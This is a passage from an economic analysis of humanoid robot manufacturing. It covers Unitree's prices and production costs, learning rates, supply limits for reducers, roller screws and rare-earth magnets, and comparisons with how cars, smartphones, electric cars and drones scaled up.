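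| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids sold | 5 | 412 | 5,215 |
| Average price (yuan) | 593,400 | 260,400 | 166,400 |
| Average production cost (yuan) | 73,200 | 80,100 | 61,300 |
| Gross margin | 88 per cent | 69 per cent | 63 per cent |
| Four-legged robots sold | 3,121 | 7,136 | 23,037 |
| Average price (yuan) | 38,300 | 32,300 | 30,300 |
| Average production cost (yuan) | 21,500 | 15,600 | 13,100 |
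| Gross margin | 44 per cent | 52 per cent | 57 per cent |

Between 2023 and 2025 the average price of a Unitree humanoid fell by 72 per cent, but the average cost of making one fell by only 16 per cent. In 2024 the price more than halved while the cost rose. Most of the price cut therefore came out of the very high profit margin that Unitree could earn when it had hardly any competitors.

The learning rate calculated from Unitree's prices between 2023 and 2025 is about 13 per cent per doubling, compared with 2 per cent when calculated from its costs. For 2025 alone, the rates are 12 per cent for prices and 7 per cent for costs.

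Part of the fall in cost comes from a change of product. Unitree's first humanoid, the H1, is full-size, while the G1, which replaced it as the bestseller, is smaller, cheaper to make and less profitable. In its prospectus, Unitree attributes the lower average price partly to this shift, along with falling production costs and price cuts in response to competition. Buyers who need a full-size robot gain little from the shift to a smaller model.

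On the other hand, counting only humanoids leaves out much of Unitree's experience. Its humanoids share parts with its four-legged robots, which it had been making for years. If the four-legged robots made since 2022 are included, the fall in humanoid costs in 2025 is about 14 per cent per doubling.

Unitree's four-legged robots provide better evidence, because the company has sold more of them over a longer period. Their average cost fell by 39 per cent in two years, faster than their price. Counting from 2022, when Gasgoo reports sales of 2,403, the learning rate is about 16 per cent. Including earlier sales would make it somewhat higher. The mix of models changed here as well, since cheap consumer models and expensive industrial ones both sold well. Still, 16 per cent is close to the Model T's rate and not far below Todd's 20 per cent.

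The prospectus also shows that materials made up 82 per cent of Unitree's production costs in 2025, up from 73 per cent the year before. Workers still do most of the assembly by hand, and all of Unitree's production machinery had cost only about 13 million yuan (less than $2 million). Automating assembly could save at most the 18 per cent of production costs that doesn't go on materials. Larger savings would require cheaper parts or fewer of them. Unitree could make some of those savings itself, because it develops and makes more than 90 per cent of its core components, according to China Daily. A manufacturer that avoided Chinese parts would start with higher costs.

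### Losses, subsidies and suppliers' margins

Prices can also fall because a company accepts losses or receives subsidies, but neither explains Unitree's prices. Government grants came to about 5 per cent of its pre-tax profit in 2025, and it could have cut its average humanoid price by more than half and still covered the cost of production. That margin also means a price war could make its robots much cheaper without any progress in manufacturing. Unitree warns in its prospectus that weaker demand from rental companies could start one.

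UBTECH, by contrast, sells its products for more than they cost to make, with a gross margin that KrASIA puts at 44.7 per cent for the first half of 2026. It still made a net loss because it spends heavily on development and sales. It will eventually have to earn that money back, so its prices can fall and stay low only if its costs fall or it spreads its development spending over many more robots.

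A robot maker's costs may also fall because its suppliers accept less profit. Leaderdrive, whose strain-wave reducers go into many Chinese robots, shows little sign of this. In its July 2026 reply to the Shanghai Stock Exchange, it reported that its gross margin fell by only 0.63 percentage points in 2025, to 36.91 per cent, while its revenue grew by 47 per cent.

Hesai, a Chinese maker of lidar (sensors that measure distance with laser light), is a less clear case. In the second quarter of 2026 it shipped 78 per cent more units than a year earlier but earned only 22 per cent more revenue, according to Pulse 2.0's *Hesai* (2026). Its revenue per unit fell by about a third, to roughly $200. The cause could be learning, smaller margins or a shift to simpler sensors. A robot maker saves the same amount in each case, but a supplier can't keep cutting its margin indefinitely.

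### Todd's calculation with newer figures

Todd's starting cost of $100,000 is far too high for today's small humanoids, but close to UBTECH's revenue per full-size factory robot. If UBTECH's overall gross margin also applies to its humanoids, each one costs about $52,000 to make. UBTECH sold 2,000 of them between the start of 2025 and the middle of 2026. Ten doublings of that total would bring it to about 2 million robots. Each robot would then cost about $10,000 at a learning rate of 15 per cent, or about $25,000 at 7 per cent, the lowest of the rates for Unitree in 2025.

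This supports Todd's estimate of roughly $10,000 per mass-produced robot and Goldman Sachs's projection, which Robots in Life gives as $15,000 to $20,000. But the calculation assumes that today's full-size robot can do the work. If a useful robot needs much better hands, makers will have to add an expensive part they have little experience with, and the cost could rise before it falls.

### Could a robot cost $2,000?

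Todd argues that the cost of a humanoid might fall another tenfold, to $1,000, because a car costs about $10,000 to make and a humanoid needs only about a tenth of the material. Todd doubles this to $2,000 because the parts for fine movement may remain hard to make.

Part of the argument is sound, because weight sets a lower limit on cost, and that limit is low for an 80-kilogram machine. Unitree makes its four-legged robots for about $1,900 on average, and Noetix sells Bumi for less. Neither robot can do a warehouse worker's job, but both show that motors, gears and computers don't have to be expensive.

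The weakness is that material accounts for little of the cost of precise parts. A smartphone weighs about 200 grams and costs far more per kilogram than a car. In a robot, much of the expense comes from grinding gears and screws to fine tolerances, then testing them. Robots in Life reports that Tesla cut the cost of a roller screw from $3,000 to $800 by making it in-house. Even at $800 each, three screws would cost more than Todd's entire robot.

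Hands make the target even harder to reach because they add so many actuators. If actuators account for 40 to 60 per cent of the cost of a $2,000 robot, makers can spend $800 to $1,200 on them. An H2 with two elaborate hands has 131 actuators, which leaves only $6 to $9 for each, including those that lift the whole body. With simple grippers it has 33, which leaves $24 to $36 for each, still a very low price for a knee actuator.

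Chips are a smaller obstacle. Nvidia introduced its Thor robot computer in 2025 at $3,499 for a developer kit, more than Todd's entire budget. But chips tend to get cheaper quickly. Todd also counts the cost of running the AI separately, by the hour, so much of the computing could happen in a data centre.

A reader of Todd's essay objected that the right comparison is with surgical robots and the chambers of chip-making machines, which can cost $3 million, rather than with cars. The reader argued that people still build such equipment by hand and that each robot would need lengthy calibration. The comparison is too pessimistic, since Unitree already sells humanoids for a few thousand dollars. The point about calibration is stronger, because lighter robots don't take less time to test.

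Under Wright's law, too, costs would fall to $2,000 only after a very large number of robots had been built. If costs fall 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output, reaching $2,000 from Todd's own starting point would take about 17.5 doublings, or nearly 4 billion robots. Reaching $1,000 would take a total of more than 30 billion. A robot that can replace a manual worker could therefore eventually cost $2,000, but forecasts for the first few hundred million robots shouldn't assume that cost.

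### Cost per hour of work

Whether a robot costs $2,000 or $10,000 may matter less than it seems. Todd calculates that a $10,000 robot working around the clock for three years costs about $0.40 per hour. Annual maintenance at a third of the purchase price doubles that, and electricity adds about $0.03. Running the AI might cost $10 an hour at first, but Todd expects the AI to become three times more efficient every year, which would make this cost negligible within six years.

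It is optimistic to assume that a robot will work nonstop for three years, because today's robots need frequent charging and their hands wear out quickly. Suppose instead that a robot works 12 hours a day at half the speed of a person. Work that takes a person an hour would cost about $3 with a $10,000 robot and about $11 with a $35,000 one, including Todd's maintenance costs but not electricity or computing. An American manual worker who earns $40,000 a year costs about $20 an hour.

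In rich countries, even a learning rate of 10 per cent could make robots cheaper than people, if they can do the job reliably. In countries where workers earn $3 or $4 an hour, employers would have little reason to buy robots unless costs fell about as fast as Todd expects. Most of the world's manual workers live in those countries, so the learning rate matters more to whether the fleet reaches a billion than to whether robots succeed in American warehouses.

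### Data for a true learning rate

Properly measuring how fast costs fall as output grows would require a maker to publish the production cost of one model, with the same joints, hands and battery, as its cumulative output doubled several times. The maker would also need to report the cost of purchased parts separately from assembly and list the prices it paid for its main components. Data on the suppliers' margins would help show whether those components had become cheaper to make.

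Unitree could use the G1 to test how fast costs fall as output grows. Suppose the G1 costs $9,000 to make, about Unitree's average for 2025. After three more doublings of cumulative output, it would cost about $6,600 at a learning rate of 10 per cent and $4,600 at 20 per cent. Exchange rates or a change of supplier could not explain a gap that wide. Unitree had built about 18,000 humanoids by August 2026, so three doublings would bring the total to about 144,000. With its planned capacity of 75,000 a year, it could reach that total before 2030.

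A second series would have to cover robots that do useful work, because a G1 on a stage doesn't wear out like a robot in a factory. It would track the total cost of the robot, its repairs and its human helpers, divided by the hours of work the robot completes. Halving a robot's price would not lower this figure if its working life also halved.

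## Whether enough precision parts can be made

Humanoids can't be built without precision gears called reducers, so the supply of these parts limits production even if the robots become cheap. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world now makes enough reducers to equip about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly thirty times the number produced in 2025. That limit can rise only as fast as suppliers expand, and reducers are slow to make.

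### How the gears and screws work

In a planetary reducer, the motor turns the central gear, or sun, and the frame that carries the circling gears turns the joint.

*ratio = 1 + (teeth on the ring ÷ teeth on the sun)*

A ring gear with 80 teeth and a sun gear with 20 give a ratio of 5:1, and two such stages in a row give 25:1. The gears are fairly ordinary, but the small gaps between their teeth add up and leave the joint with some play.

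In a cycloidal reducer, the ratio depends on the number of lobes on the disc. A disc with 39 lobes inside a ring of 40 pins gives a ratio of 39:1. The RV reducer, a cycloidal type common in large factory arms, adds a planetary stage in front to reach 100:1 or more.

A strain-wave reducer cuts motor speed 100:1 in one stage, for example with 200 teeth on the flexible cup and 202 on the ring. But the cup bends twice in every turn of the motor. At 3,000 turns a minute, that is 3.6 billion bends in 10,000 hours, so a tiny flaw in the steel can grow into a crack.

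How hard a planetary roller screw pushes depends on its lead, the distance the nut moves per turn.

*force = 2π × torque × efficiency ÷ lead*

A roller screw with a lead of 5 millimetres and an efficiency of 80 per cent converts a torque of 1 newton-metre into a push of about 1,000 newtons, roughly the weight of a 100-kilogram load. A ball screw works in a similar way, but its balls touch the thread only at points, so it carries less load and wears out sooner. Some humanoids use an inverted roller screw, which has its long thread on the inside of the nut.

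### Why factories make them slowly

A planetary gear starts as a steel blank. A lathe turns it to shape, a hobbing machine cuts the teeth with a rotating spiral tool, and a furnace hardens the steel. Hardening warps the gear slightly, so a grinding machine has to remove the last few hundredths of a millimetre. The thin cup of a strain-wave reducer would warp too much, so makers usually heat-treat the steel first and then cut the teeth slowly into the tougher metal.

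Small errors matter because a robot's joints sit one after another, and each adds error to the position of the hand. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz considers strain-wave gears well beyond what most machine shops can make, in *America Cannot Lose the Robotics Race*. An executive at Harmonic Drive Systems, the Japanese market leader, describes the work as repeated rounds of machining and measuring in JAXA's *Producing high-precision products through a process of processing and measurements carried out*.

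Screws are even harder to make. A grinding wheel must follow every turn of the thread, and for an internal thread it must be small enough to fit inside the nut. The machines that do this well are scarce, take a long time to arrive and then need lengthy checks, according to a broker's note summarised in 中财网's *冷成形突破丝杠量产瓶颈 人形机器人降本加速* (2026). The broker expects suppliers to turn to cold forming, which presses the thread into shape and leaves little finishing to do. Leaderdrive, China's largest maker of strain-wave reducers, has reached a yield of 80 per cent in machining roller screws, according to 中财网's *人形机器人量产加速 绿的谐波龙头优势全面爆发* (2026).

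Endurance testing takes longest, and more machines can't shorten it. Laifual, Leaderdrive's main Chinese competitor, says its reducers last more than 10,000 hours, according to JCN Newswire's *來福諧波招股進行中* (2026). To confirm that lifespan at normal speed and load, a new supplier would have to run its reducers day and night for nearly 14 months. A robot that works 12 hours a day would reach 10,000 hours in a little over two years and might then need replacement reducers.

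Schaeffler, a German supplier of car parts and bearings, stamps strain-wave reducers because machining them, as the industry does now, takes too long for mass production, its China head, Chen Xiangbin, said in August. He also said that assembling a single robot joint still takes dozens of bolts (张佳星, *世界机器人大会上，专家热议*, 2026). Schaeffler has finished its validation tests and plans mass production in 2027 (The Robot Report, *Schaeffler plans to mass produce gearboxes for humanoid robots in 2027*, 2026), but it has not disclosed its capacity or any customers (humanoid.guide, *Schaeffler targets 2027 for humanoid gearbox production*).

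### Epoch AI's ceilings

Denain and Rivière divide the world's yearly output of each part by the number in one humanoid:

*ceiling = world output of the part ÷ number of that part in each robot*

Suppliers make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids at six per robot. They also make about 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough for the same number at four per robot. The next table lists all the production ceilings below 5 million humanoids a year.

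| Part | World output | Per humanoid | Ceiling (humanoids a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain-wave reducers | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |
| Torque sensors | – | – | 1.25 million |
| High-resolution encoders | – | – | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | – | – | 1.5 million |
| Ball screws | – | – | 2.5 million |
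| Lead screws | – | – | 2.5 million |
| Motion controllers | – | – | 3.75 million |
| Servo motors | – | – | 4.5 million |

The figure of 12 strain-wave reducers per robot is calculated from the other two figures in that row. Most of a humanoid's remaining parts are plentiful. Factories make 7 billion cameras a year, 31 billion miniature sensors like those that detect motion in phones, and tens of billions of bearings. They also make 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries a year, so even 50 million robots with packs the size of the H2's would use less than 3 per cent of a year's output.

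### How far to trust the ceilings

Denain and Rivière stress that these are theoretical maximums, which could be reached only if every part went into one kind of robot. Other customers will keep buying parts. The 570,000 robotic arms built in 2025, for example, had about 3.4 million joints. If half of those joints contained a cycloidal reducer, the arms used 1.7 million of the world's supply of 2 million, and the remaining 300,000 would equip only about 70,000 humanoids a year.

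Humanoid makers were already shipping robots at a rate of 64,000 a year in the third quarter of 2026, yet they don't seem to have run short of cycloidal reducers. Many of their robots are small, and many designs probably use few or no cycloidal reducers. One parts list, in *Humanoid Robot BOM DD* from the anonymous stock-research site jpstock-reports, has 14 strain-wave reducers, 12 small planetary reducers in the hands, 14 screws and no cycloidal reducers. A shortage of one type of reducer may therefore lead makers to change their designs rather than stop production.

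The figure of 12 million strain-wave reducers looks too high. *Harmonic Drive Systems stock (JP3608600008)* (2026) cites market research that puts world output at 2.41 million in 2024. Harmonic Drive Systems can make 3.47 million in 2026, according to 中财网's *人形机器人爆发 谐波减速器国产替代加速* (2026), and China's robot industry used about 1.4 million in 2025, for a total of about 5 million. Smaller makers and customers outside robotics would add to that, but they are unlikely to add another 7 million. At 12 per robot, 5 million reducers would equip about 400,000 humanoids and 2.41 million only 200,000, so strain-wave reducers could run short before the other two types.

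The roller-screw ceiling is doubtful too. Makers produced only about 15,700 roller screws for humanoids in 2025, according to MarketPublishers' *Global Humanoid Robot Roller Screw Market Growth 2026-2032*. The broker's note gives 14 screws per Optimus, so that output would be enough for about 1,100 robots. The ceiling of 1.5 million presumably includes screws for aircraft and factory machinery, which may be the wrong size or too expensive for a robot's leg.

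Other errors make the ceilings too low. Denain and Rivière say their figures for motors, roller screws, torque sensors and encoders are probably lower bounds because public data are scarce. Some robot makers also produce their own reducers and motors, which may not appear in sales statistics. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has said that estimating demand for robot parts is "nearly impossible" without a standard parts list and better data. The ceilings are best read as accurate to within a factor of two or three.

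### If robots need fingers

These ceilings are for a humanoid with simple hands. Denain and Rivière give about 50 actuators for each hand of Tesla's current Optimus, but that may be the total for both hands. Tesla presented a hand with 22 independent movements in late 2024. With one motor for each movement and a few for the wrist, such a hand would need about 25 actuators. It would need closer to 50 only if separate motors bent and straightened each joint. At 25 actuators per hand, an H2 with two such hands would have 81 actuators rather than the 131 calculated earlier.

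The next table adds a reducer for each hand actuator to the 22 reducers in the body, using Denain and Rivière's output figures.

| Actuators in both hands | Reducers per robot | Ceiling if fingers use planetary reducers | Ceiling if fingers use strain-wave reducers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 500,000 | 1 million |
| 50 | 72 | 54,000 | 194,000 |
| 100 | 122 | 28,000 | 107,000 |

Even 50 finger actuators per robot would cut by almost 90 per cent the number of robots that could be built with the supply of planetary reducers. But the supply of large reducers is a poor guide to the supply for fingers, which need much smaller gears, often from a different production line. Only 10.6 per cent of the strain-wave reducers that Laifual shipped in the first half of 2026 were 52 millimetres across or smaller, though that was twice the share of a year earlier. Finger motors are just as specialised.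 Li Xiaoyu, who founded the materials company Qingdao Yunlu, told Zhang Jiaxing that motors 6 to 8 millimetres across need both better materials and better manufacturing.

### What suppliers are building

China's output of robot reducers rose by 44.4 per cent in the first three quarters of 2026, according to official statistics cited in *机器人减速器上市公司持续推进产品研发* (王镜茹, 2026). The article also covers the plans of Fulin Precision, a car-parts maker. The figures below for Xiling Power come from *西菱动力：第一条产能约10万台/年的谐波减速器产线已经调试完毕* (每日经济新闻, 2026), and those for Nanpeng come from *常州南鹏人形机器人用精密减速器项目正式竣工* (睿思网, 2026).

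| Company | Product | Yearly capacity | Expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic Drive Systems (Japan) | Strain-wave reducers | 3.47 million in 2026 | More in North America, amount undisclosed |
| Leaderdrive (China) | Strain-wave reducers | About 640,000 in 2025 | 1 million more, now due at the end of 2028 |
| Laifual (China) | Strain-wave reducers | 540,000 in the first half of 2026 | To 800,000 |
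| Xiling Power (China) | Strain-wave reducers | About 100,000, ready in November 2026 | Second line under construction |
| Nanpeng (China) | Planetary and strain-wave reducers | 300,000 planned | Plant completed in October 2026 |
| Fulin Precision (China) | Complete joints | 2 million planned | Agreement signed in October 2026 |

Leaderdrive's delay in building its new plant shows that weak demand, not manufacturing difficulty, limited expansion until recently. It made 433,700 reducers in 2025 but used only 68 per cent of its capacity, and by June 2026 it had spent 8.39 per cent of the money it raised for the plant, according to 证券时报's *定增募投扩产项目进度仅8.39% “大牛股”绿的谐波拟赴港融资*. It moved the completion date from the end of 2026 to the end of 2028 and blamed low utilisation in earlier years.

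Laifual is already much closer to its production limit. It ran at 95.1 per cent of capacity in the first half of 2026 and had orders for more than 400,000 reducers at the end of July, according to 虎嗅网's *宇树自研减速器，绿的谐波开始准备“Plan B”* (2026). Those orders equal about nine months of output. Its average cost per reducer fell by 27 per cent in a year, to 351 yuan (about $52), so it has reason to expand even if prices keep falling.

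Fulin's low budget is some reason to doubt its plan. The company intends to spend 250 million yuan on the first phase, or 125 yuan for each joint it could make per year. Leaderdrive budgeted about 1.4 billion yuan for a million reducers and 200,000 actuators, nearly ten times as much per unit. Fulin may plan to assemble joints mostly from purchased parts, in which case its plant would add few reducers to the world's supply.

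Japanese suppliers are cautious. Harmonic Drive Systems expected 2.5 billion yen (about $16 million) of humanoid orders in the year to March 2026 and said they might double or triple the year after, according to *This Japanese stock is surging on positive outlook for humanoid robot orders* (2025). Even tripled orders would fall short of the 10 billion yen the company had once targeted for that year, so it has little reason to add capacity ahead of demand.

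Excluding Fulin's, the expansions in the table that come with figures add about 1.7 million reducers a year by the end of 2028, equal to about a third of the roughly 5 million strain-wave reducers estimated above. Denain and Rivière expect a larger increase, with reducer output on present plans reaching twice today's level by 2028 and four times by 2030, enough for 1.5 million to 3 million humanoids a year. Their forecast is reasonable because the table misses many small makers, and China's recent growth rate, if it lasted, would double output in under two years and quadruple it in under four.

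Denain and Rivière think output could plausibly rise 10- to 30-fold after a demand shock, enough to support 5 million to 15 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Achieving that in three years would require output to double every 7 to 11 months. Laifual's shipments grew by 112 per cent in the year to mid-2026, which is close to the slower of those rates, but its monthly capacity took almost three years to triple. The whole industry would also need enough machine tools to grow that fast. Two Japanese companies and a German one hold 69 per cent of China's market for computer-controlled machine tools, according to US government findings cited in The Body Problem, a robotics newsletter. The upper half of the range probably depends on stamping and cold forming working as well as their developers hope.

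### Magnets and export licences

Nearly every joint motor in a humanoid contains magnets made of neodymium, iron and boron, the strongest kind available. Estimates of how much magnet material a full-size robot needs vary, but 3 kilograms is a reasonable middle figure. The world makes very roughly 250,000 tonnes of these magnets a year, so 500,000 robots would use less than 1 per cent of a year's output.

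China refines about nine tenths of the world's rare earths and makes a similar share of the magnets made from them. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them. The seven include dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers add so that magnets keep their strength in hot motors. China's magnet exports in May were about three quarters lower than a year earlier, but they recovered over the summer as officials issued more licences.

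Tesla was the most prominent robot maker to complain about China's export licences for magnets. Musk said in April 2025 that China wanted assurances that the magnets for Optimus would not have a military use. The licences probably contributed less to Optimus's delay that year than problems with the robot's hands. Chinese robot makers buy their magnets at home and don't need a licence. Foreign makers can't avoid the problem simply by buying American components, which also rely heavily on Chinese parts and materials, as SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* notes.

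Substitutes for rare-earth magnets exist, but they add weight. Ferrite magnets contain no rare earths and cost little, but they store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy. A motor that uses them must therefore be larger for the same torque, which is a serious drawback in a robot's forearm. Magnet makers can also put dysprosium only in the parts of the magnet that need it most, or leave it out if the motor stays cool. Leaving it out would avoid the need for dysprosium licences, but the magnets would still depend on Chinese neodymium.

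### Designs that avoid the scarce parts

Designers can use fewer precision gears if the motor supplies more of the joint's torque. Humanoid.guide gives gear ratios of 5:1 to 10:1 for legs with this design, compared with 50:1 to 160:1 for strain-wave units in the arms. A single planetary stage is enough for such low ratios, and it is cheaper and easier to make than a strain-wave unit. Low-ratio gears also turn easily when something pushes on the joint, so the robot can estimate force from the motor's current and may not need a torque sensor.

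Low gearing requires a stronger motor. The H2's strongest leg joints produce 360 newton-metres. Ignoring friction, the motor must supply 3.6 newton-metres with a 100:1 reducer and 36 with a 10:1 reducer. The stronger motor needs more copper and magnet material, and more current to hold the robot up. Low gearing therefore eases the shortage of reducers but increases dependence on magnets.

In a tendon-driven hand, motors in the forearm pull cables that run to the fingers. The motors and gears can be larger and more ordinary than ones that have to fit inside a finger. But the hand still needs a motor for each independent movement, and cables stretch and fray. A simpler hand links several finger joints so that one motor moves them all. 王镜茹 reports that Zhaowei, a Chinese maker of miniature drives, sells linked hands for heavy work and hands with a motor at each joint for delicate tasks.

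New materials could also help. Harmonic Drive Systems agreed in September 2026 to develop a resin strain-wave reducer with the manufacturer NPR-Riken, according to the company's filings. Moulding plastic is much faster than cutting steel, though a resin gear would probably suit fingers and wrists better than knees.

### What runs out at each level of output

The last table shows how many parts would be needed at three levels of robot output. It assumes Denain and Rivière's simple robot and the 3 kilograms of magnets used above. The figure for current motor production is the ceiling of 4.5 million robots multiplied by 22 motors per robot.

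| Part | Made per year now | For 500,000 robots | For 5 million | For 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 3 million | 3 million | 30 million | 300 million |
| Cycloidal reducers | 2 million | 2 million | 20 million | 200 million |
| Strain-wave reducers | 2.4–12 million | 6 million | 60 million | 600 million |
| Servo motors | 100 million | 11 million | 110 million | 1.1 billion |
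| Magnets | 250,000 tonnes | 1,500 tonnes | 15,000 tonnes | 150,000 tonnes |

At 500,000 robots a year, strain-wave reducers are likely to be the part in shortest supply, but they probably won't stop production. If robot output doubled every nine months from the third quarter's rate, it would reach that level in late 2028. Reducer output should have about doubled by then, and many of the robots will be small or have low-ratio legs. This is the firmest of the three judgements because it depends mostly on plants that already exist or are being built.

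At 5 million robots a year, precision reducers as a group would probably limit production. If the same nine-month doubling continued, the industry would want that many robots in the spring of 2031. If reducer output grew everywhere as fast as it did in China in 2026, it would be nearly six times as large by then, raising Denain and Rivière's ceiling from 500,000 robots to just under 3 million. To reach 5 million, suppliers would have to increase output faster, or designers would have to use fewer reducers. If buyers insist on strong legs and skilful hands, roller screws and finger gears could run short earlier, because very few companies make them in volume for robots today.

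At 50 million robots a year, magnets could well be the part that limits production, because robots would take more than half of today's magnet output while electric cars and wind turbines compete for the rest. Gear makers would need to expand a hundredfold, but they work with ordinary steel and can add machines in many places, whereas new rare-earth mines and refineries often take a decade. Naming magnets as the limit is little more than an informed guess, since motors with far less rare-earth material could appear well before anyone builds 50 million robots a year.

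## How fast cars, phones, electric vehicles, drones and weapons were scaled up

Other industries also began with scarce parts, few factories and uncertain demand, and their growth shows how quickly makers can overcome these problems. Humanoid makers built more than 10,000 robots in a year for the first time in 2025 and will probably pass 100,000 a year in 2027. The table shows when five other products reached the same levels, with the time since the previous level in brackets. Electric cars include plug-in hybrids.

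| Product | Counted from | 10,000 a year | 100,000 a year | 1 million a year | 10 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, United States | 1900 | 1903 | 1909 (6 years) | 1916 (7 years) | 1965, with trucks (49 years) |
| Smartphones, world | 1994 | 1994 | Unknown | By 2002 (8 years from 10,000) | 2004 (about 2 years) |
| Electric cars, world | 2011 | By 2011 | 2012 (at least 1 year) | 2017 (5 years) | 2022 (5 years) |
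| Electric cars, China | 2011 | 2012 | 2015 (3 years) | 2018 (3 years) | 2024 (6 years) |
| Consumer drones, world | 2010 | 2010 | By 2011 (about 1 year) | By 2015 (about 4 years) | Probably not by 2023 |

### Why phones grew faster than cars

The car figures are American factory sales from Cain's *Motor-vehicle factory sales, by vehicle type*, which starts in 1900. Sales doubled about every 22 months between 1903 and 1916. Car makers had to build up much of their own supply of parts, and early cars were expensive and unreliable. The Model T, introduced in 1908, gave Ford's factories a settled design that justified special machinery. Ford made 2,011,125 of them in 1923, according to Best Selling Cars Blog's *USA* (2011), equal to more than half of all American factory car sales that year. Then the market became saturated and the Depression came. Car sales fell by three quarters between 1929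 and 1932 and did not pass the 1929 level until 1949.

The first smartphone, IBM's Simon, sold about 50,000 units in 1994, but IBM withdrew it after six months. The Science Museum's *Simon says be smart* explains that the mobile internet, which would have made it useful, hardly existed. Makers shipped 1.71 million smartphones in the first quarter of 2003, up 423 per cent from a year earlier, according to Silicon Republic (2003). That implies an annual rate of about 1.3 million in early 2002. The research firm IDC counted 9.6 million shipments for the whole of 2003, The Register reported. In 2004, shipments of phones running the Symbian operating system alone reached 14.38 million, according to All About Symbian's *Symbian Announce Q4 2004 Figures* (2005).

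Smartphone production grew so fast because an established industry was already making mobile phones in large numbers. Makers shipped 533 million mobile phones of all kinds in 2003, and smartphones were less than 2 per cent of them. The iPhone had a similar advantage. In the first full quarter after its launch, Apple sold 1.12 million iPhones and 10.2 million iPods (Apple, 2007), so its contract manufacturers were already used to assembling small electronics by the million.

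Smartphones are also the only product in the table that reached hundreds of millions of units a year. Canalys (2007) counted 39.4 million in 2005, and a table from the University of North Dakota gives 486 million for 2011.

Consumer drones used cameras, motion sensors and batteries from the phone industry. The French company Parrot launched its AR.Drone in 2010 and sold about 283,000 over 2010 and 2011, according to UAS Vision. Sales fell from 218,000 in 2012 to 181,000 in 2013. Parrot then released more models, including small cheap ones, and sold over 700,000 drones in 2014, according to its *2014 full-year growth target achieved* (2015). Its Chinese rival DJI grew even faster, mainly because of one successful model, the Phantom. DJI's revenue rose from $4.2 million in 2011 to $130 million in 2013, according to DroneLife's *Drone sales numbers* (2015).

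Gartner (2017) put sales of all civilian drones at 2.15 million in 2016, up 60 per cent, which implies about 1.34 million in 2015. Growth then slowed. China, which makes most of the world's consumer drones, delivered 3.17 million civilian drones in 2023, according to Xinhua's *China's general aviation manufacturing industry burgeons* (2024). Denain and Rivière's figure of 16 million for 2025 includes military drones. Demand from hobbyists and photographers was enough to bring sales quickly to a million drones a year, but apparently not to 10 million. Humanoid makers, which still sell mostly to laboratories and entertainers, may face a similar limit.

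### Electric cars and their governments

The electric car is the closest of these products to a humanoid in price and complexity. Worldwide sales rose from 50,000 in 2011 to 125,760 in 2012 (US Department of Energy, *Global Plug-in Light Vehicle Sales Increased by About 80% in 2015*, 2016). They passed 1 million in 2017 (International Energy Agency, *Global EV Outlook 2018*, 2018) and 10 million in 2022 (EMSNow, *IEA*). Sales in China passed 1 million in 2018 (US Department of Energy, *More Than 1 Million Plug-in Vehicles Were Sold in China in 2018*, 2019) and reached 11 million in 2024 (International Energy Agency, *More than 1 in 4 cars sold worldwide this year*, 2025).

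When car companies started making electric vehicles, they already had factories, dealers and suppliers for nearly everything except the battery and the electric drive. Government policy created much of the demand. The IEA named subsidies, stricter fuel-economy rules and restrictions on conventional cars as the main causes of growth (Daily Sabah, 2019). The IEA's *Strong policy and falling battery costs drive another record year* also lists cheaper batteries as a cause.

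Electric car sales have remained sensitive to policy. They grew by at least 30 per cent in every year of the 2010s except 2019, when growth dropped to 6 per cent after China changed its rules and car markets shrank, according to the IEA's *Electric car sales this year resist Covid-19’s blow to global car market*. Outlook Business (2026) reports that electric car sales fell by 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, largely because of policy changes such as a new purchase tax in China.

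The IEA underestimated how fast electric car sales would grow. In 2019 it expected them to reach 10 million a year by 2025, but they reached that level in 2022. Sales doubled about every 18 months as they grew from 1 million to 10 million a year, but growth is no longer exponential. Sales have risen by about 3.5 million a year for five years in a row, according to the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026*. At that pace, doubling from the present 20 million would take almost six years.

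### A Chinese target missed by a factor of sixty

The Chinese figures look smooth only because they begin in 2011. According to Encyclopedia.pub, the government had earlier aimed to raise yearly production capacity for electric and plug-in hybrid cars and buses from 2,100 in 2008 to 500,000 by the end of 2011. It offered subsidies and ordered electricity companies to build charging stations in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin. Lee reports in *Over 8000 new energy vehicles sold in China in 2011* that manufacturers sold 8,159 vehicles that year. As a sales forecast, the capacity goal would have been about sixty times too high.

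The cars had funding and official support, but few people wanted them. Sales took off only after the government renewed its incentives in 2013 and 2014 and better models appeared. Wang (2016), whose count includes buses and trucks, reports that sales rose from 74,763 in 2014 to 331,092 in 2015. More than a third of the vehicles sold in 2015 were not passenger cars, so bus companies and other fleets were major buyers. MarkLines' *New Energy Vehicle trends in China* (2016) reports that China came within 3 per cent of a later target of 500,000 vehicles by 2015. That target must have been a running total, because output in 2015 alone was well below it. China reached yearly sales of 500,000 five or six years after the date by which it had meant to have the capacity to make that many.

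### What humanoids share with these products in 2026

Small humanoids for research and entertainment have many of the advantages that helped drones scale up. Their makers work close to China's electronics suppliers, designs such as Unitree's G1 are good enough to sell, and buyers don't need the robot to earn back its price.

Full-size humanoids for factories are in a weaker position. Their reducers, screws and fingers are hardly like car parts, although Binder argues that a humanoid uses broadly the same kinds of parts as a car. Contract manufacturers are available, but they can't assemble parts that nobody makes in volume. China subsidises the industry and its state firms buy many robots, as they did with electric buses.

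The two missing conditions are a finished design and proven demand. Tesla was still changing parts of Optimus in October, and only 18 per cent of humanoids went to factories and warehouses in the first half of 2026. In those respects, factory humanoids resemble Chinese electric cars in 2011 or the Simon smartphone in 1994 more than the iPhone in 2007. That could change quickly, since humanoids mostly need better software and hands, and AI has been improving fast. Smartphones took off within about eight years of the Simon's failure.

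### Growth after a sudden jump in demand

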